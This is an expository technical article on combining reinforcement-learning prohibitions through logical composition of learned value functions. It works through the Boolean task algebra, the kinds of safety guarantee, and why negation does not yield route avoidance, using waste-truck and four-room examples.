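# Combining prohibitions by logical composition of learned value functions

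## Prohibitions, value functions and what counts as a guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns by trial and error which actions bring the highest total reward. Training often takes millions of attempts, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse it. In one approach, the agent learns several tasks separately and then combines them with "and", "or" and "not" to perform a task it has never trained on. Prohibitions, which here require the agent to keep out of a given set of states, are natural candidates for this approach. However, an agent that has separately learned to keep out of set A and to keep out of set B can still fail to keep out of both when the two prohibitions are combined.

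*Run-Time Task Composition with Safety Semantics* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2024) describes a case where such combination would be useful. A waste truck collects from M residential or commercial zones and delivers to one of N processing plants. It must avoid residential zones while carrying hazardous waste, but it sometimes has to enter them to collect waste, so they can't be permanently excluded from its routes. Training for every case separately takes one policy for each collection zone and two for each plant, M + 2N in all. Leahy and colleagues would instead train six policies, one for each type of zone (residential, commercial, trash, recycling, hazardous waste) and one for avoiding residential zones. The truck would then combine them while driving, according to its load.

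The saving grows quickly with the number of prohibitions. If each of n prohibitions can be on or off, there are 2^n combinations, which is 1,024 for ten prohibitions and more than a million for twenty. An alternative is to add a yes-or-no flag for "carrying hazardous waste" to the truck's description of its situation and train once. Leahy and colleagues accept that this works for a single condition, but each further flag doubles the number of situations the agent has to learn.

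### A truck on six squares

As an example, a truck moves around a town of six squares in two rows. The top row holds, from left to right, the depot, a residential street and the processing plant; the three squares below are commercial. The state is the square the truck is in. In each state the truck has five actions, a move in each of the four directions and "stay", and a transition takes it from one state to the next. Transitions are deterministic if an action in a given state always has the same result, and stochastic if chance affects the result, as on an icy road. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard name for such a model, a Markov decision process, and its main restriction, which is that the next state and reward may depend only on the present state and action. The truck's cargo must therefore be part of either the state or the task.

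The rewards, taken from *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020), are −0.1 for every step, which encourages the agent to finish quickly, and 2 for choosing "stay" at the goal. An episode, or one run from start to finish, ends when the truck stays in a possible destination, here the residential street or the plant. These states are called absorbing because nothing further happens once the agent has stopped there. Driving through a destination does not end the episode, and staying anywhere else gives a reward of −0.1 and changes nothing.

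A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value function, or Q-function, gives for each state s and action a the expected total reward of taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Until the episode ends, it satisfies the equation

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the reward, s′ the next state, E the average over chance, and γ a discount factor of at most 1 that shrinks later rewards. Let γ be 1 here. From the depot, moving right leads through the residential street to the plant in two moves, so its value is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Moving down leads round by the commercial squares in four moves and has the value 1.6. The greedy policy picks the action with the highest value in each state, and so it drives through the residential street.

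### Turning a prohibition into a reward

A destination prohibition forbids ending an episode in certain states but allows passing through them. A designer can put one on the residential street by giving a low reward, say 0, for staying there and keeping the reward of 2 for the plant. The truck still takes the short way along that street. A route prohibition forbids entering the states at any time, so the designer needs to add a penalty p for each entry. The short way is then worth 1.8 − p, while the detour is still worth 1.6. With p = 0.1, the greedy policy still drives down the residential street. With any p above 0.2, it takes the detour, and a penalty of 5 gives the same route and total reward as one of 500, because the truck never incurs it.

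Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, proved that this holds quite generally in deterministic systems with discounting. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids the forbidden states forever, wherever that is still possible, and is also the best of the policies that avoid them. No action can keep a truck out of a residential street, for example, if it is already moving too fast to stop in time. The states from which some policy can keep a route prohibition forever form the safe set, or viability kernel. The proof assumes that an agent outside the safe set fails within some fixed time. The required penalty grows exponentially with the ratio of that time to how far ahead the agent looks, so a penalty that looks large to the designer may still be too small.

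### Rewards, values or policies

*Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2023) defines a composite task by applying a function to the rewards of the separate tasks, while everything else about the environment stays the same. For "and" the function takes the lower reward, and for "or" the higher. This defines the combined task, but the agent still has to learn it. Composition without further learning, also called zero-shot composition, instead applies a function to the Q-functions already learned for the separate tasks. It is exact if the result equals the Q-function that training on the combined rewards would have reached. In general it is not exact, and the paper proves only bounds. For "and", the true value of an action is at most the lower of its two separate values, so using that lower value as the estimate can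 overstate the true value but never understate it. Overstating is the worse error for a prohibition, because the agent may then choose an action it should avoid.

The agent could also combine policies, letting each one recommend an action. A recommendation carries less information than action values because it leaves out how much worse the other actions are. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars had each subagent report its values to an arbitrator, which picked the action with the highest sum. They found that the combined agent behaves suboptimally when the subagents use Q-learning, because each subagent's values assume that it alone will choose every later action. With Sarsa, which learns the value of the actions actually taken, the combined agent becomes optimal, but the subagents have to learn while working together, so they can't be composed without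 further learning.

Combining ordinary value functions can produce a very poor policy. Suppose the truck is on an open grid, with destination X one square to its left, Y one square to its right and Z three squares up. One task rewards stopping in X or Z and another rewards stopping in Y or Z, so only Z satisfies both. For the X-or-Z task, moving left is worth 1.9, every other move is worth 1.7, and "stay" is worth 1.8 because it wastes a step before going left. The values for the Y-or-Z task are the mirror image. Taking the lower of the two values for each action gives 1.7 for every move and 1.8 for "stay", so the greedy policy never moves the truck. Nangue Tasse and colleagues explain that an ordinary value function records only what the nearest goal is worth, and here neither task's nearest goal is Z.

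Their remedy is to make the destination an input, an idea older than its use in logical composition. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm for goals that change while the agent acts. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single function of state and goal that gave usable values for goals not seen in training. In the usual set-up, as *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes it, every goal g has its own reward function and the agent receives g along with the state. The extended value function Q(s, g, a) of Nangue Tasse and colleagues also takes the task into account. It gives the value of action a in state s when the agent is to end in g, counting the task's reward for g and a very large penalty for ending anywhere else. On the open grid, it supplies the missing value of going up to Z.

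### Five guarantees

"The truck avoids residential streets" can mean at least five things. In the table, F is the set of states the prohibition covers.

| Guarantee | What it requires | The truck with hazardous waste |
|---|---|---|
| Never stopping in F | The last state of every episode lies outside F | May drive down a residential street, may not end its route there |
| Never entering F | Every state of every episode lies outside F | Takes the detour |
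| Entering F as rarely as the task allows | No other way of reaching the goal enters F fewer times | Crosses one residential zone where the only other road crosses two |
| Bounded probability | The probability of entering F at any time in an episode is at most δ | Slides into a residential street on at most one icy trip in a hundred |
| Bounded expected cost | The average total cost per episode is at most a budget ξ | Spends on average at most half a time step per trip in residential streets |

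The middle guarantee, a minimum-violation path, comes from Leahy and colleagues. They count violations by region, so two adjoining residential squares make one violation, and they treat every labelled region other than the goal as equally undesirable. They obtain such paths by setting penalties that are each a fixed multiple of the one below. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a multiple of 10, the penalty is 1 for passing through an unwanted region and 10 for ending in a destination that does not meet the task. The multiple is the number of extra steps the truck will drive to avoid one unwanted region, so if it is too low, the truck will drive through the region instead of around it.

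The last two guarantees are easy to confuse. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines both, along with stricter forms that must hold with probability 1, and gives the inequality that connects them: the probability of ever entering F is at most the expected number of time steps spent there. A budget of 0.01 steps therefore ensures a probability of at most 0.01, but a budget of one step or more does not rule out entering on every trip. Conversely, a probability of 0.01 does not ensure a budget of 0.01 steps. A truck that enters a residential street on one trip in a hundred and gets stuck there for fifty steps averages half a step per trip. A truck that enters on every second trip and leaves after one step has the same average, but its probability of entry is 0.5. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres,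 Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point for robots, noting that a budget with a suitable cost function can imply the bound on probability but that the two requirements are not equivalent.

Penalties work well for route prohibitions but not for limits that permit some risk. Massiani and colleagues show this with a system that has two actions, one safe and one that earns a reward and then fails. The risk limit allows the unsafe action one time in ten, and the best permitted policy takes it exactly that often. This policy is optimal only when the penalty is exactly 10, but at that penalty both actions have the same value, so always failing and never failing are also optimal. A greedy policy therefore has no way to select the one-in-ten rate. When the guarantee is a non-zero probability or budget, a Q-function that includes a penalty may fail to meet it even for a single prohibition.

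A truck that never leaves the depot satisfies four of the five guarantees, because only the minimum-violation guarantee includes the goal. Reaching the goal therefore needs a separate guarantee. Nangue Tasse and colleagues call a policy proper if it is certain to reach an absorbing state eventually. Leahy and colleagues also require that state to satisfy the task, which is a more useful standard for a truck with a load to deliver.

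### What it means to preserve a guarantee

Suppose the agent has learned a separate policy for each of n prohibitions. When started from any state in a certain set, each policy keeps its prohibition in one of the five senses and to some degree. A combined policy preserves the guarantee if it keeps every prohibition in the same sense and to the same degree from every starting state where all the separate policies kept theirs. A truck that never entered residential streets has lost the guarantee if it now enters them even rarely. So has a truck that slid into them on 1% of its trips and now does so on 2%. The guarantee doesn't cover whether the truck still reaches the plant, which is tested separately.

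The definition limits violations of each prohibition separately, so the overall violation rate can be higher. If the truck breaks each of ten prohibitions on at most 1% of its trips, it may break at least one of them on as many as 10%. Guaranteeing 1% overall therefore requires a stricter limit for each prohibition. The definition also does not assume that preservation is possible. If every road to the plant crosses either A or B, no policy can avoid both and still deliver, and that failure is not due to the method of combination.

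Exact composition preserves a route prohibition only if the combined reward already enforces it. In the six-square town with a charge of 0.1, a combination could reproduce the correct value function exactly and the truck would still drive down the residential street, because the reward was too weak to prevent it. Exactness is also unnecessary, since small errors in every value do no harm as long as the same action still has the highest value in each state.

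"Not A and not B" means the same as "not (A or B)", one of De Morgan's laws, so an agent that must avoid both could either negate each task and join the results with "and", or join the tasks with "or" and negate once. Value functions always satisfy this law if "and" takes the lower value, "or" takes the higher, and "not" subtracts the value from some fixed function c, because min(c − x, c − y) = c − max(x, y) for any numbers x and y. The law therefore holds even when both sides are wrong, so checking it does not show that the composed values are correct. A guarantee requires proof that c − Q is the value function of the intended prohibition, and that the lower of two such functions is the value function of both prohibitions together.

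Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that, in a deterministic world, the operations on extended value functions match those on tasks, provided the tasks differ only in which destinations they reward. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, trace this to the tasks having only two possible rewards for stopping. Each task then amounts to the set of destinations that earn the higher reward, and sets obey De Morgan's laws. A route prohibition does not reduce to a set of destinations, because its value depends on the route taken. Leahy and colleagues train "avoid A" as a separate task when they want strict avoidance, instead of computing it by subtraction. They also point out that the best route avoiding both A and B may not be the best route for either prohibition alone.

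## The Boolean task algebra, where only destinations differ

An agent can combine prohibitions exactly, with no further learning, if they concern only where an episode may end. Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that, in deterministic worlds, such tasks and their value functions each form a Boolean algebra, in which "and", "or" and "not" follow the same rules as they do for sets. An earlier paper, *Will it Blend?* (2018), had already shown how to compose value functions exactly for "or". That case is easier because the best destination for "A or B" is always the best one for A or the best one for B, and ordinary value functions cover both. For "and" and "not", the best destination may be one the agent would not choose for any of the original tasks.

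### What the tasks have in common

The proof covers a family of tasks in a single environment. The tasks share the same states, actions and deterministic transitions. They also share the same rewards for actions outside the absorbing states, so they differ only in the reward for stopping at each destination. In the truck's town, every task has the same streets and the same penalty of 0.1 per step, and only the reward for stopping in the residential street or at the plant can change. A designer can therefore write a prohibition on stopping at a destination as a task in this family, but not a penalty for driving through a street, unless every task includes that penalty.

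Nangue Tasse and colleagues do not discount later rewards, and they assume that the value of a policy that never stops falls without limit. The charge for each step ensures this. They also allow only two rewards for stopping, one for wanted destinations and one for unwanted ones, here 2 and −0.1. The universal task pays 2 at every destination, and the empty task pays −0.1 at every destination. The three operations on tasks are then operations on their rewards:

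- A and B: min(r_A, r_B)
- A or B: max(r_A, r_B)
- not A: r_universal + r_empty − r_A

At a destination, the universal and empty rewards add up to 1.9, so negation turns 2 into −0.1 and −0.1 into 2. Everywhere else, the reward is −0.1 for every task, and the operations leave it unchanged. The negation of "stop in a top room" therefore gives a reward of 2 for stopping anywhere except in a top room, which makes it a destination prohibition.

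This reading of "not" depends on having only two rewards. Nangue Tasse's master's thesis, *A Task Algebra For Agents In Reinforcement Learning* (2020), compares this case with graded rewards on a grid where the agent may stop on any square. If the reward for stopping rises gradually towards the left wall, its negation rises towards the right wall, so "not left" means "go right" instead of prohibiting the left wall. With two rewards, "not left" prohibits stopping at the left wall and makes all other squares equally good.

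Graded rewards also break some laws of Boolean logic. A destination with a reward of 0.95, halfway between −0.1 and 2, still has a reward of 0.95 after negation, so "A and not A" gives 0.95 there when it should give −0.1. In the thesis, a request for left, not left, bottom and not bottom sends the agent to the centre of the grid. De Morgan's laws still hold, but a contradiction is no longer equivalent to the empty task. Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2025), in *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the same three formulas for graded rewards and point out that the choice of highest and lowest reward changes what "not" means.

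### A value for every destination

The extended value function Q̄(s, g, a), which has the destination g as an extra input, comes from an extended reward:

- r̄(s, g, a) = r̄_min if the agent stops in a destination s other than g
- r̄(s, g, a) = r(s, a) in all other cases

The penalty r̄_min must not exceed either r_min, the lowest ordinary reward, or (r_min − r_max) · D, where r_max is the highest ordinary reward and D, the diameter, is the number of steps on the shortest route between the two states furthest apart. With rewards between −0.1 and 2 and a diameter of 10, the penalty has to be −21 or lower. A trip to the correct destination loses at most 1 on the journey and 0.1 for stopping there if it is unwanted, so its total is never below −1.1 and stopping at the wrong destination is never the better choice. In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest using the lowest number that the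 data type can hold.

This penalty is meant to make the agent learn the way to every destination. It applies in every task, to permitted and forbidden destinations alike, so it is not what enforces a prohibition. A truck that trains on "stop at the plant" also learns how to reach the residential street and what stopping there is worth in that task, which is −0.1 minus the deductions for the trip.

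Nangue Tasse and colleagues train these functions with a modified form of Q-learning. The agent keeps a list of the destinations where its episodes have ended. After each step it updates its value for every destination on the list, so one trip improves its knowledge of all of them. However, a destination joins the list only after the agent has stopped there, so the agent must stop even at destinations that a later task will forbid in order to learn about them. Frasco, Jarvis and Nangue Tasse (2026), in *Learning World Value Functions with Successor Representation and Vision Models*, call this a weakness because the agent has to interact exhaustively with every state that matters for the reward. Training a real truck this way would include some of the behaviour that the prohibition is meant to prevent.

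For each action, the agent takes the highest value over all destinations, Q(s, a) = max over g of Q̄(s, g, a), and then picks the action with the highest Q(s, a). Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that this maximum equals the task's ordinary value function, so adding the destination as an input loses no information about the task's values.

### Why the combination is exact

Take a destination g that the agent can reach. Because of the penalty, the best policy for g always ends in g. All rewards on the way there are the same in every task, so the best route is also the same in every task. Let C(s, g, a) be the total reward along that route when it begins with action a, leaving out the reward for stopping. Each step costs 0.1, so C is negative. For every task M,

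Q̄_M(s, g, a) = C(s, g, a) + r_M(g).

Only r_M(g), the reward for stopping, depends on the task. The lower of two such values is therefore

min(C + r_A, C + r_B) = C + min(r_A, r_B),

and the right-hand side is the value of g in the task "A and B", which pays the lower of the two rewards. The same step works for "or" with the maximum. For negation,

(C + r_universal) + (C + r_empty) − (C + r_A) = C + (r_universal + r_empty − r_A).

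Two of the three route costs cancel, correctly leaving one. Negation needs the universal and empty value functions because only reversing the sign of Q̄ would also reverse the sign of the route cost, and the agent would prefer the most distant destination.

Some values do not have this form, because the agent can't reach g or because the action ends the episode in the wrong place. These values are the same number x in every task, and min(x, x), max(x, x) and x + x − x all equal x. Each operation therefore gives the exact value function of the combined task. The agent can apply further operations to the result, so formulas of any length also give exact values.

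The proof does not use the restriction to two rewards, so composition is also exact for graded rewards. The restriction is needed only for the laws of logic to hold. *World Value Functions* (2022), which calls extended value functions "world value functions", separates the two results in the same way.

The proof does need the reward for stopping at g to be a single number. Suppose a truck can end its trip at the plant by unloading at the north or south dock. Task A gives a reward of 2 only for the north dock, and task B gives the same reward only for the south dock. Both value functions then give the plant a value of 2 minus the penalty for the journey, and so does their minimum, although no way of unloading satisfies both tasks. Treating each dock as a separate destination removes the problem. Nangue Tasse states the condition in the thesis, where it allows each task to be identified with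 a set of destinations. The condition holds in the grid experiments because "stay" is the only action that ends an episode.

The order of the operations also matters. Suppose the truck is on the open grid where it stood still under ordinary value functions, but takes the minimum of the two tasks' values separately for each destination. X and Y, on either side of the truck, each receive the low reward from one of the tasks, so their values fall below zero for every action. For Z, three squares up, moving up is worth 1.7, staying 1.6 and each of the other moves 1.5. The truck then takes the highest value over destinations and drives up to Z. Taking the highest value before the minimum would give the same result as ordinary value functions, and the truck would stay still.

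Nangue Tasse also proved a discounted version in the thesis. Steps give no reward, stopping gives a reward between 0 and some maximum, and stopping at the wrong destination gives 0. The value of g is then γ^T · r_M(g), where T is the length of the route. The tasks share the positive factor γ^T instead of a sum, so min(γ^T · a, γ^T · b) = γ^T · min(a, b).

### Four destinations

Suppose an agent stands in a building with one destination in each of four rooms. Top-left is 2 steps away, top-right 5, bottom-left 4 and bottom-right 7. Each step reduces the agent's total reward by 0.1. The agent has learned the tasks "top" and "left" and must now avoid stopping in any top or left room. The table gives the value of each destination when the agent takes the best route to it.

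| | Top-left | Top-right | Bottom-left | Bottom-right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route cost | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| Universal task | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Empty task | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Top | 1.8 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Left | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| Not top | −0.3 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Not left | −0.3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.3 |
| Not top and not left | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1.3 |

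The value of bottom-right under "not top", for example, is 1.3 + (−0.8) − (−0.8) = 1.3. Each value in the last row is the lower of the two values above it. The highest value in the last row is 1.3, so the agent goes to bottom-right.

An agent trained directly on the combined task would arrive at the same row. Bottom-right would have a value of 2 − 0.7 = 1.3, and each of the other rooms would have a value of −0.1 minus the penalty for its route. Taking the higher of the "top" and "left" values and negating once would also give this row. Neither learned task rewarded stopping in bottom-right, but the agent can still find it because the extended value functions include the route to every destination, whether or not stopping there is rewarded.

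### The experiments of 2020

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the method in Four Rooms, a standard grid world of this kind, with a destination in the centre of each room and the same rewards of 2 and −0.1. They gave each of the four destinations a two-digit binary number and used each digit to define one base task, "top" or "left". The agent composed sixteen tasks from these two, one for each possible set of wanted rooms, including "top or left but not both" and "neither top nor left".

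In general, K base tasks give up to 2^(2^K) combinations, while "or" alone gives 2^K − 1. In a larger version with 40 destinations, the paper's formula requires six base tasks, although the caption to its graph says seven, and using only "or" requires 40. The 2^(2^K) figure counts different formulas, many of which can describe the same task. Forty destinations have 2^40 subsets, so there can be at most about 1.1 trillion different tasks. But in the initial learning, an extended value function took more steps than an ordinary one, by a constant factor, over 100 runs.

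The researchers ran each of the sixteen composed policies for 100,000 episodes from random starting positions. When all the assumptions held, the policies were optimal. The researchers then broke the assumptions by adding a small reward for being near a destination, letting the episode continue when the agent entered a destination belonging to another task, and making the agent slip in a random direction with some probability. For most tasks, the average return stayed at or very close to the optimum.

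However, average return is a weak test of a prohibition. An agent that stops in a forbidden room in one episode out of a hundred loses about 2.1 in that episode, or 0.021 per episode on average. Its return would still look very close to optimal, but it would no longer be guaranteed to avoid stopping in that room.

The second experiment used a video game in which the agent sees only an image of 84 by 84 pixels. The agent moves through a two-dimensional world containing six objects, squares and circles in blue, beige and purple, and ends the episode by picking one up. A neural network estimated the extended value function from the current image and an image of the goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained one network to collect blue objects and another to collect squares. They then composed "blue or square", "blue and square" and "blue or square but not both", and compared the average returns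 over 1,000 episodes with the optimum. They concluded that the agent could act optimally in the new tasks without further learning.

In a harder version, the objects changed position in every episode and the agent collected a wanted object by touching it. It could therefore no longer pass over one wanted object to reach another, and the learned values dropped sharply around these objects. The composed policies still performed well. The researchers expected the network's errors to matter far more than the broken assumptions.

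The game provides less evidence about prohibitions than the grid does. Of the three combinations, only "blue or square but not both" contains a negation, which rules out the blue square, and none combines two prohibitions. *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same operators to follow instructions in ordinary language. In its example, an agent that has learned to collect red objects and to collect keys can then collect red keys, or anything that is not red, without more training.

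### Two value functions are enough

The base tasks are unnecessary. The last term in the equation Q̄ = C + r_M(g) can take only two values, so each destination has only two possible slices, where a slice is the part of the extended value function that belongs to one destination. *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* noted this in 2022, and Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved it and worked out the consequences in June 2026. If g is a desired destination in a task, the task's slice for g is the one from the universal task, and otherwise it is the one from the empty task.

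The table of four destinations shows the same pattern. The row for "top" takes 1.8 and 1.5 from the universal task and −0.5 and −0.8 from the empty task, and the values in every row below it also come from those two tasks. The agent can therefore combine tasks through set operations on their desired destinations, using intersection for "and", union for "or" and complement for "not", without any arithmetic on values. The desired destinations are bottom-left and bottom-right for "not top", and top-right and bottom-right for "not left", so only bottom-right satisfies both. The agent copies the universal slice for bottom-right and the empty slices for the other three rooms, which gives the last row of the table.

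This reduces training. The original method learns ⌈log2 |G|⌉ base tasks for |G| destinations, and negation also requires the universal and empty tasks, which makes 2 + ⌈log2 |G|⌉ value functions. That is 4 functions for 4 destinations, 6 for 16 and 12 for 1,000. The new method always learns two. These can be for the universal and empty tasks or any other pair in which each destination is wanted in exactly one task, such as "top" and "not top". Each function still needs a slice for every destination, so a table of its values grows in proportion to the number of destinations.

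Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared the methods in grids with 4, 8 and 16 destinations. With up to 5,000 training episodes for each function, both gave identical returns. With less training, selecting slices gave higher returns. The researchers suspect the cause is that partly trained value functions do not yet have the right order. In the exact functions, the universal slice is never below the empty one, so the minimum and maximum always pick a whole slice. Before training is complete, the minimum and maximum can take some values from one slice and some from the other.

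In the video game, over three runs, the original method needed fewer training steps per network to reach the same final return, but it trained four networks instead of two and so needed more training in total. Selecting slices also made composition faster, and in the grids this advantage grew with the number of destinations. The additional base tasks did not improve the final policies in any environment.

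These results show that the algebra adds little in a deterministic world. The agent does the difficult part, learning the way to each destination, before it combines anything, and the logic is then used only to select which destinations are wanted. Nangue Tasse's thesis showed in January 2020 that tasks with two stopping rewards correspond to sets, and the 2026 result extends this to what the agent has to learn. For any destination the agent can reach, the best universal and empty values differ by a constant, 2.1 in the example, so a designer who knows both rewards could calculate one from the other. An agent with a list of permitted destinations and one function for reaching goals, of the kind Kaelbling described in 1993, would behave the same way.

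Taking the minimum or maximum of value functions has an advantage over selecting slices because it doesn't require a list of the desirable destinations for each task. An agent that has learned "blue" from rewards alone may have no such list. But the list is easy to make, since in a deterministic world one stop at each destination reveals the task's reward there, and the agent has to stop at every destination during training anyway. Composition is exact in this setting because a destination prohibition is a list of places, so the exactness is poor evidence that "and" and "not" will work on value functions for other kinds of prohibition.

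### When exact composition keeps the prohibition

If the combined reward is too weak, the agent can break a destination prohibition as well as a route prohibition. Suppose a long wall puts bottom-right 25 steps away instead of 7, while the other distances stay the same. Under "not top" alone, the agent goes to bottom-left, which is worth 1.6, and under "not left" alone, it goes to top-right, which is worth 1.5, so each policy obeys its prohibition. When the two are combined, bottom-right is worth 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, while stopping in top-left is worth −0.3. The agent therefore stops in top-left and breaks both prohibitions, even though every number in the composed value function is correct.

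This happens because an unwanted destination gives a reward only 2.1 lower than a wanted one, which equals the penalty for 21 steps. When the nearest permitted destination is more than 21 steps further away than a forbidden one, stopping at the forbidden one gives a higher total reward. Each added prohibition makes this more likely because it removes permitted destinations, and the nearest remaining one may be far away.

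A designer can prevent this by making the difference between the two stopping rewards larger than the step penalty times the diameter. If no two squares are more than 29 steps apart, lowering the unwanted reward from −0.1 to −1 is enough. The theorems hold for any two reward levels, so composition stays exact.

Another remedy is for the agent to leave out the empty slices and take the highest universal value over the permitted destinations only. It then never heads for a forbidden destination, however far away the permitted ones are. This step is an addition to the method of Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, which keeps the empty slices in the composed function.

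The discounted version avoids the problem differently. If a forbidden destination gives a reward of 0, any permitted destination the agent can reach has a higher value. But the difference can be very small. With the thesis's discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 2, a destination 100 steps away has a value of about 0.012, so a small error in the learned values could reverse the order.

If the difference between the rewards is large enough, composition preserves the first of the five guarantees, that the agent never stops in F. From any state where the agent can reach a destination that all the prohibitions permit, the combined policy ends in such a destination. It is certain to arrive because driving forever incurs a larger total penalty than any trip. Each step of this argument depends on a separate assumption.

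| Step | Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy for g ends in g | The penalty for a wrong destination outweighs any saved travel, and never stopping costs more than any trip | The slice for g records the value of doing something else |
| The route to g is the same in every task | Tasks share their transitions and all rewards outside the destinations | Two prohibitions favour different routes, and the lower value overstates what the agent can achieve |
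| Each action leads to one known outcome | Transitions are deterministic | One action can end in several destinations, so their slices are no longer independent |
| Stopping at g has one value per task | The reward depends on the destination and not on the last action | "And" promises a reward that no action earns |
| "Not" turns wanted into unwanted | Stopping has only two possible rewards | Destinations with a middle reward stay attractive after negation |
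| The agent chooses a permitted destination | It can reach one, and the difference in reward exceeds the extra travel cost | The agent stops in a forbidden destination |

The guarantee covers only the last state of an episode, so the agent may still walk through top-right on its way to bottom-right.

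## Negation, and the difference between not stopping and never entering

In the Boolean task algebra, "not A" prohibits stopping in A but allows driving through it. Suppose the truck in the six-square town has learned task R, "stop in the residential street", and computes "not R" from it. If the truck is at the depot and heading for the plant, moving right takes it through the residential street. This move is worth 1.8 in the universal task, −0.3 in the empty task and −0.3 in task R, so its value under "not R" is 1.8 + (−0.3) − (−0.3) = 1.8. The same calculation gives 1.6 for moving down, which takes the truck round by the commercial squares. The truck therefore drives through the residential street, which is correct under the algebra's definition of the task.

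This depends on the rule, from the grid experiments of Nangue Tasse and colleagues, that only "stay" ends an episode. If entering the street also ended the episode, the truck could not drive through it, so forbidding the street as a destination would also forbid it as a route. But then no truck could drive through the street in any task, even one carrying no hazardous waste. Leahy and colleagues object to the algebra for this reason, since their truck must avoid residential zones on some trips and collect from them on others.

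Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023) wrote in an earlier version of *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* that the algebra "cannot handle problems of avoidance". They consider avoidance the more standard meaning of "not". Both meanings are ordinary negations, but of different statements. The negation of "the truck stops in A" is "the truck stops somewhere else", while the negation of "the truck is in A at some time" is "the truck is never in A". The algebra can only express statements about where the truck stops. As Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof showed, each of its tasks amounts to a set of destinations. Negating a task gives the complement of that set, which is also a set of destinations and contains no information about routes.

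### Why the values for reaching A cannot be reversed

A designer might try to get the stronger meaning by training the agent to enter A and then reversing the sign of the values. Suppose entering A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, all other steps give 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The truck is at a fork. If it turns left, it reaches a junction, where it can enter A on its next move or turn onto a road that never leads to A. If it turns right, it follows a one-way street with no turnoffs and enters A on its sixth move.

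| Action at the fork | Value for reaching A | Reversed value | True value for avoiding A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the junction | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Right, into the one-way street | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.59 |

With the reversed values, the greedy policy turns right and is certain to enter A, whereas with the true values it turns left and never enters A. The value for reaching A is calculated for a truck that chooses all its later actions to get there, so reversing it gives the value for a truck that avoids A now but tries to reach it from the next move on.

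At the junction, the truck can either enter A or avoid it with certainty, so the highest probability of reaching A is 1 and the lowest is 0. An agent trained to seek A learns about the highest probability, but avoidance depends on the lowest. A more elaborate formula would not help if it used only the action's learned value. Moving to the junction and moving to the last square of the one-way street both have the value 0.9 for reaching A, but their true values for avoiding it are 0 and −0.9.

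Adamczyk and colleagues define the negated task by replacing every reward r with −r, and proved that its true value is at least −Q, where Q is the value function of the original task. The proof computes both value functions in rounds, each of which looks one step further ahead. Let Q_k be the original task's value after k rounds and N_k the negated task's value. After one round, N_1 = −r = −Q_1. If N_k is at least −Q_k for all states and actions, then the next round gives:

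- N_{k+1}(s, a) = −r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of N_k(s′, a′)]
- which is at least −r(s, a) + γ · E[max over a′ of −Q_k(s′, a′)]
- which equals −r(s, a) − γ · E[min over a′ of Q_k(s′, a′)]
- which is at least −r(s, a) − γ · E[max over a′ of Q_k(s′, a′)] = −Q_{k+1}(s, a)

The bound therefore holds after every round and for the final values, whether transitions are stochastic or deterministic. The last step replaces the lowest value of the next action with the highest, which changes nothing only if all available actions have the same value. The truck has no choice in the one-way street, so −Q is exact there. At the junction, the two actions have values of 1 and 0, so −Q is too low by 0.9 · (1 − 0) = 0.9.

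The paper also gives an upper bound, −Q + C. For negation, C is the value of another task, whose reward at each step is γ times the expected difference between the highest and lowest values of Q in the next state. At the fork, this bound gives the correct value for both actions. However, C is itself the solution to a reinforcement learning problem, so the agent would need more training to obtain it.

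Understating an action's value is usually safer than overstating it, but only if the actions stay in the right order. Here the reversed function understates the value of turning left by 0.9 and is exact for turning right, so turning right looks better even though it is worse. A lower bound on each action's value is therefore not enough to preserve a route prohibition.

### Three kinds of path

Leahy and colleagues instead add penalties for the regions an agent passes through. They label parts of the environment, for example as residential or commercial, and count a label each time the agent enters a region. A path satisfies a task if its last label does. They then distinguish three kinds of path:

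- A pure path enters no labelled region except the destination.
- A minimum-violation path enters as few labelled regions as possible, when no pure path exists.
- A prioritised-safety path never enters certain named regions, and enters as few of the others as possible.

Suppose a truck carrying hazardous waste can reach the plant by three roads. The shortest crosses one residential zone, a longer one crosses two commercial zones, and the longest crosses no labelled zone. The longest road is a pure path, so the truck should take it under either rule. If that road is closed, the minimum-violation path goes through the residential zone, because it crosses fewer zones, while the prioritised-safety path goes through the two commercial zones.

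Leahy and colleagues use η for the multiplier between successive penalty levels. The right-hand column of the table uses a step penalty of 0.1 and η = 30.

| Event | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Taking one step | R_step | −0.1 |
| Passing through a labelled region other than the destination | η · R_step | −3 |
| Passing through the region named in a "not" | η² · R_step | −90 |
| Ending at the intended destination when it does not satisfy the task | η² · R_step | −90 |
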